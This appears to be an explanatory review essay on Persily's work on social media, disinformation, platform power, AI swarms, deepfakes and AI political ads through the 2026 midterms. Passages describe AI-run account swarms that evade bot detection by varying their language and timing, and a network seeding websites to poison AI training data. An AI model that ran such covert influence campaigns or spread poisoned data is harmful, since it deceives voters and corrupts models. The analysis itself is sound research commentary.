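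Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They estimated that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

The top of that interval is about the size of Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, so the voting estimate alone doesn't quite rule out an effect large enough to matter there. But the interval applies to Twitter users, who were only about a fifth of American adults. Unless the effect spread to people who didn't use Twitter, it would have been several times smaller across the whole electorate. Posts seen mostly by committed Republicans also seem unlikely to have won Trump many new votes.

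The study has other limits. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see Russian posts, and they knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. Few Democrats saw much Russian content, so the study provides little evidence on whether it could have persuaded potential Clinton voters to stay at home. The study also leaves out Facebook and the hacked material that Russian intelligence passed to WikiLeaks. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, which could have reduced trust in elections.

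The sovereignty argument holds even if the Russian posts had little or no effect on votes, because a government can object to secret foreign campaigning whether or not it works. But if the posts changed few votes, it is harder to justify remedies that do harm of their own, such as removing the anonymity that dissidents and whistleblowers need.

### Accounts run by AI

The Internet Research Agency needed people to write its posts, which limited how much it could publish and how quickly it could test new messages. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI can remove these limits. They define a swarm as a group of AI-run accounts that work towards a shared goal, keep their own identities and memories, and vary what they write. The accounts also adapt to people's responses with little human supervision and can operate across several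 platforms.

A swarm could hide all three things in Persily's list at once. It could also evade the methods used to count bots in 2016, since its accounts could post at an ordinary pace and have convincing profiles. Newer methods look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, but a swarm could evade these too by varying its language and timing. Schroeder and colleagues consider false consensus the main danger, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it.

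The 2025 paper's argument is about what a swarm could do. Its evidence includes laboratory experiments in which language models changed deeply held beliefs, but the participants had agreed to pay attention, while a swarm would have to compete with everything else in a feed. According to the paper, the harms would depend on how platforms and governments respond. It gives one example of a related tactic that seems to be in use already. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. This tactic relies on websites rather than accounts posing as people.

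Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Small AI models on ordinary computers can cheaply write short political posts in the voice of an invented person, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated real-world campaign. In a more modest documented use, a state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

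The 2026 paper predicts that teams of people and AI will come before autonomous swarms. People would supply local knowledge and political judgement, while AI would translate, vary the messages and keep up the false identities. Such teams are closer to Persily's "cyborgs" of 2017 than to his bots.

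## Platforms as political institutions, and Persily's later work on data access and AI

Trolls, bots and their AI successors all need a platform to carry and rank what they post. Persily ends his Journal of Democracy essay with the companies that own the platforms, which he calls "the new intermediary institutions for our present politics". An intermediary institution stands between candidates and voters and filters what voters hear and whom they can choose. His argument has five steps:

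1. Political parties and legacy media will not return in anything like their old form.
2. Google, Facebook and Twitter have taken their place, with far more power than legacy media had at their height.
3. Nobody created these companies mainly to serve democracy or to inform voters, and politics is a small part of what they do.
4. Their businesses reward relevance, engagement and popularity, and truth comes far down the list.
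5. The companies are therefore badly placed to fix what went wrong in 2016, even if they want to.

The fourth step works differently for each company. Google succeeds by giving users relevant results, but results that fit a user's past choices too closely become a filter bubble. Facebook wants to keep its users engaged, and many people find false or outrageous posts more engaging than accurate ones. Twitter promised its users anonymity and favoured popular posts.

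Persily gives no measure for the second step. The word "intermediary" also suits the media's old role better than the parties', because platforms influence what voters hear but don't nominate candidates. Platforms came closest to a party's power to exclude a candidate in January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol. Both had reinstated him by early 2023, and he won the presidency again in 2024.

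### The rules adopted after 2016

Within two weeks of the 2016 election, Google and Facebook acted against falsehoods spread for profit, which Persily considered the easiest problem to address. Google barred sites from its advertising network if they hid or misrepresented their identity or purpose, and Facebook made a similar change. Google still had a similar rule for publishers in 2025.

Facebook also let users flag individual stories as fake, and outside organisations such as Snopes and the Associated Press checked them. If two of these organisations judged a story false, Facebook left it up but labelled it as disputed by fact-checkers and warned people who were about to share it. Persily expected little from this, because a popular story has usually done its damage before a label appears.

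Facebook dropped the "disputed" labels in December 2017, partly because a strong warning could harden people's belief in a story. It kept the fact-checkers and later introduced other labels. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, and the programme closed there in April. Meta replaced it with notes written by users, which appear only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful.

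Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified the change by saying that the fact-checkers had been politically biased. Persily had foreseen this complaint in 2017, when he wrote that false news and hate speech tended to come more from one side of politics, so companies that restricted them would inevitably be accused of bias. His point holds whether or not the fact-checkers were fair, because a company that wants users from both parties has a reason to drop a rule that one party resents.

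Twitter widened its policy on hateful conduct, let users hide tweets containing words they chose, and made it easier for bystanders to report abuse. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he cut its moderation staff, restored many banned accounts, and narrowed the hateful conduct policy.

Other companies also cut back moderation. In *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from before the 2024 elections, Persily argued that Musk's changes widened the range of moderation policies other platforms could consider acceptable. He also blamed political pressure from investigations and lawsuits, and the companies' own earlier mistakes, such as their handling of stories about Hunter Biden's laptop. In the 2017 essay, by contrast, the main obstacle to reform was the business model. A business model can explain why a company was reluctant to moderate in the first place, but not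 why so many companies first expanded moderation and then reduced it.

### What the later draft added

In his draft *The Internet's Challenge to Democracy*, Persily lists six features of online communication that strain democracy: velocity, virality, anonymity, echo chambers, monopoly and the loss of sovereignty. Five of them are in the 2017 essay, and the draft reuses the essay's description of virality as the coin of the realm. Monopoly is the only new heading, which develops the essay's claim about the platforms' power.

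The draft is more sceptical about echo chambers than the essay is. Persily finds "mixed support (at most)" for the idea that most people hear only from their own side. According to Facebook, news made up about 4 percent of the average user's feed. People's online friends are about as politically mixed as their offline friends, and sometimes more so, because they include old schoolmates and distant relatives. Persily still thinks echo chambers can harden the views of people who seek them out, but nobody knows how many people that is.

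Persily argues that Google and Facebook pose a problem for competition law because monopolists usually do harm by raising prices, but these companies charge their users nothing. Their power over advertising is more obvious. They had recently taken about 73 percent of new advertising money, which drained income from local newspapers in particular.

Persily doubts that breaking up the companies would do much for democracy. Facebook would still rank its newsfeed without Instagram, and Google its search results without YouTube. Any ranking puts some posts or results at the top and pushes others off the page, so a dominant platform favours some political messages over others even if nobody there intends to. Its rules on acceptable speech may also govern more speech than the law does.

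This account of the platforms' power is clearer than the 2017 essay's, but it still doesn't show that they have more power than the old television networks had. According to the draft itself, Walter Cronkite, the CBS news presenter, could hold the attention of a third of Americans each evening. Persily has since moderated the claim, saying in an interview after the 2024 elections (Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy*) that social media had split among many more platforms and that some of the earlier concerns were now less pressing.

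### Access to platform data

Outsiders can't measure the effects of a platform's ranking without data that the company holds. In April 2018, weeks after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Persily and the Harvard political scientist Gary King founded Social Science One to get such data for researchers. A group of academics would learn what data Facebook had and decide which questions outside researchers could study. Foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would have no right to approve the findings before publication.

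The data came late, mainly because of disputes over privacy, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. In February 2020 Facebook released data on about 38 million web addresses that its users had shared. It had added random noise to protect individuals, which made small effects hard to detect. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify. By then researchers had worked with the flawed data for more than a year, and they had no independent way to check it.

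Persily also edited *Social Media and Democracy* (2020) with Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University. The book reviewed research on disinformation, polarisation, hate speech and possible reforms, and argued that scholars needed far better access to data. Most of the strongest evidence on 2016 comes from Twitter, which was then more open to researchers than Facebook.

After his experience with voluntary sharing, Persily drafted a model law in 2021 to make large platforms share data with approved researchers, and he argued for the idea before Senate committees. Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar took it up that December in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under their proposal, the National Science Foundation would approve research projects, and platforms would then have to supply the data under privacy safeguards. A bipartisan group of senators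 reintroduced the bill in 2023, but it lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to give data to vetted researchers who study risks to society.

In the 2017 essay, Persily describes the companies' own changes and proposes no law, so the bill belongs to his later work. But it follows naturally from the essay, in which he repeatedly admits that nobody knew how large the effects were.

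### AI as an amplifier

Persily's main essay on AI, *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, appeared in September 2024 in the *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford collection modelled on *The Federalist Papers*, and a law journal reprinted it in 2025. Persily (2024) starts from the principle that AI helps all actors, good and bad, pursue the goals they already had. A foreign intelligence service whose staff write poor English can now produce disinformation that reads like a native speaker's writing. A challenger with little money can produce advertisements and hold conversations with voters that once only a well-funded incumbent could afford.

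A 2026 operation resembled the first example. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation.

The slides compare AI with social media, problem by problem:

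| Problem | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Spreads it | Produces it |
| Manipulation | Advertising, microtargeting, echo chambers | The same, but cheaper and more precise |
| Privacy | Platforms mine their users' data | Users, including governments, mine data on whole populations |
| Bias | Hate speech and slanted newsfeeds | Biased output, and users who get around a model's safeguards |
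| Company power | Control over information and advertising | Few large language models, though some are open |

Persily expected less from AI disinformation than many others did, because making a false story more cheaply doesn't solve the liar's main problem if its reach depends on people passing it on. According to Stanford Law School, he gave two possible reasons to fear synthetic media: it might be "uniquely persuasive", or it might reach people that other media could not. In the slides he noted that US campaigns hadn't widely used Photoshop to fake images, though it was already good at it.

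### Deepfakes in 2024

A deepfake is realistic synthetic sound, image or video of a real person. Early evidence from 2024 fits Persily's expectation. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected estimates from several countries of how much election misinformation and viral content came from generative AI:

| Where | What researchers or companies counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
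| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | under 1% |

In Britain, researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the general election. Such counts can miss fakes that nobody recognised, and they measure how common AI content was, not its effect on the people who saw it. One well-timed fake could matter more than many others. The usual example is Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate apparently discussing electoral fraud spread two days before the 2023 election. His pro-Russian opponent won, but Simon and Altay point out that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already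 strong there, and that the recording's effect is unknown.

Simon and Altay also argue that persuading voters is hard with any technology. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on their turnout or their feelings about the candidates.

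The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, offered a rival and more worrying explanation after interviewing campaign professionals in 2025 about the previous year's elections. It said that AI companies' own policies had helped to prevent harmful uses, but that those norms were now breaking down. If so, the low numbers for 2024 are a poor guide to later elections. If Simon and Altay are right, the damage would still be limited, because voters would be no easier to persuade.

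### Panic and the liar's dividend

Persily says deepfakes had little effect, and in the abstract of his 2024 essay he writes that panic over AI "has proven to be more of a democracy problem" than AI imagery itself. He points to surveys in which most Americans expected AI disinformation to determine the outcome of the 2024 election. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024) summarises his reasoning that people who hear exaggerated accounts of AI may come to distrust all media, which would harm democracy more than an occasional deepfake.

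Persily published this claim about six weeks before the US election, so "has proven" was premature. The surveys show that people were worried, but not that the worry reduced trust or changed anyone's behaviour. And if AI imagery did almost no harm, panic could have done more harm than the imagery without doing much.

In the Stanford Engineering interview, Persily said that deepfakes rarely deceived voters in 2024 and that he more often saw politicians dismiss true material as fake. Other writers call the gain from this tactic the liar's dividend. Persily thinks the tactic is worse for democracy than the fakes, because most of what people see is true and they need to believe it to make decisions. People who doubt everything also tend to retreat to the sources their own side trusts.

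Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but are less sure that the tactic works. They found limited evidence that politicians can gain from it, and no systematic research showing that claiming "it's just AI" had changed a major political story. Politicians denied true reports long before AI, and their supporters often believed them. A small German experiment does support Persily's worry about trust. People who saw one deepfake then rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning it was fake. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted.

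The liar's dividend also makes it hard to separate the effects of panic about deepfakes from the effects of the deepfakes themselves, as Persily's comparison requires. A politician can plausibly call a real recording fake only if convincing fakes exist and voters know about them. The excuse might be less believable if voters were less alarmed, but it would become more believable as deepfakes improved.

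Persily's view of public alarm has changed since 2017. He wrote then that the impact of fake news "might be indeterminate but deserving of attention", and his essay helped attract that attention. In 2024 he counted such alarm among the harms. The two positions are compatible if attention means research and alarm means telling voters that a technology will decide an election. But the press reaction to his 2017 essay showed that scholars can't easily control which of the two their work encourages.

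### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US midterms were a harder test, because campaigns themselves used generative AI openly and on a larger scale. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found in early October that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, because state laws differed. Two weeks later, Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Spending of $137 million is still small compared with the more than $15 billion spent on the 2024 election cycle.

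The ads do not seem to have won many races. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a post-election report for National Public Radio, Javaid (2026) describes heavy Republican losses and strategists who said that campaigns were still learning to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. But the results are weak evidence about the ads' effect, because a party can lose for many reasons and its ads may still have moved some votes.

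They are even weaker evidence about trust. Before the vote, Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reported experts' fears that voters would begin to doubt real material, a concern close to Persily's. AI offers voters little help in checking what is real. In tests by the Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but Ahmed reports that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

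### The power of AI companies

The American Political Science Association set up a task force on AI in autumn 2025, with Persily, Tucker and Taeku Lee as its chairs (APSA, 2026). The task force released draft chapters of its book in May 2026. The *Introduction* (2026) names four themes that run through the book: "the unprecedented power of a small number of AI corporations", opaque results that researchers can't reproduce, bias, and the lack of agreed standards for evaluating AI.

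The concern about company power resembles the 2017 argument about platforms, but Persily has been cautious about applying it to AI. In the interview he saw reasons to doubt that one chatbot would come to dominate as Google dominates search. Anyone can download an open model and adapt it, which makes room for competitors. Open models also help criminals and hostile governments, so he thought regulators could not treat AI as they might treat a few social media companies.

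The task force's chapter on campaigns and elections, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026), finds that AI persuasion can be more effective than traditional methods, and takes it more seriously than Simon and Altay do. It also warns that control could pass to platforms and other well-resourced actors. The finished book, APSA (2027), is due in January. It mainly argues that AI's effects depend on laws, institutions and political choices as well as the technology.

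Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, share the concern about power and would shift attention away from deepfakes altogether. They predict that AI could replace communication between citizens and their representatives, concentrate wealth and power until only the outward form of democracy remains, and further weaken the businesses that produce reliable news. Studies of deepfakes in a single election can't test these forecasts. The third is closest to Persily's original concern, since he also held that politics suffers when the institutions that inform voters decay.

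Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) calls the task force's book a successor to *Social Media and Democracy*, and in it Tucker says that studying social media helped prepare the editors for AI. The slides also compare the two technologies. The 2017 essay is more loosely connected to the AI work, through shared themes such as voters who can't tell what is true and companies with power over political speech. In the interview, Persily also returns to anonymous speech and says that AI makes it harder still to tell people from machines.
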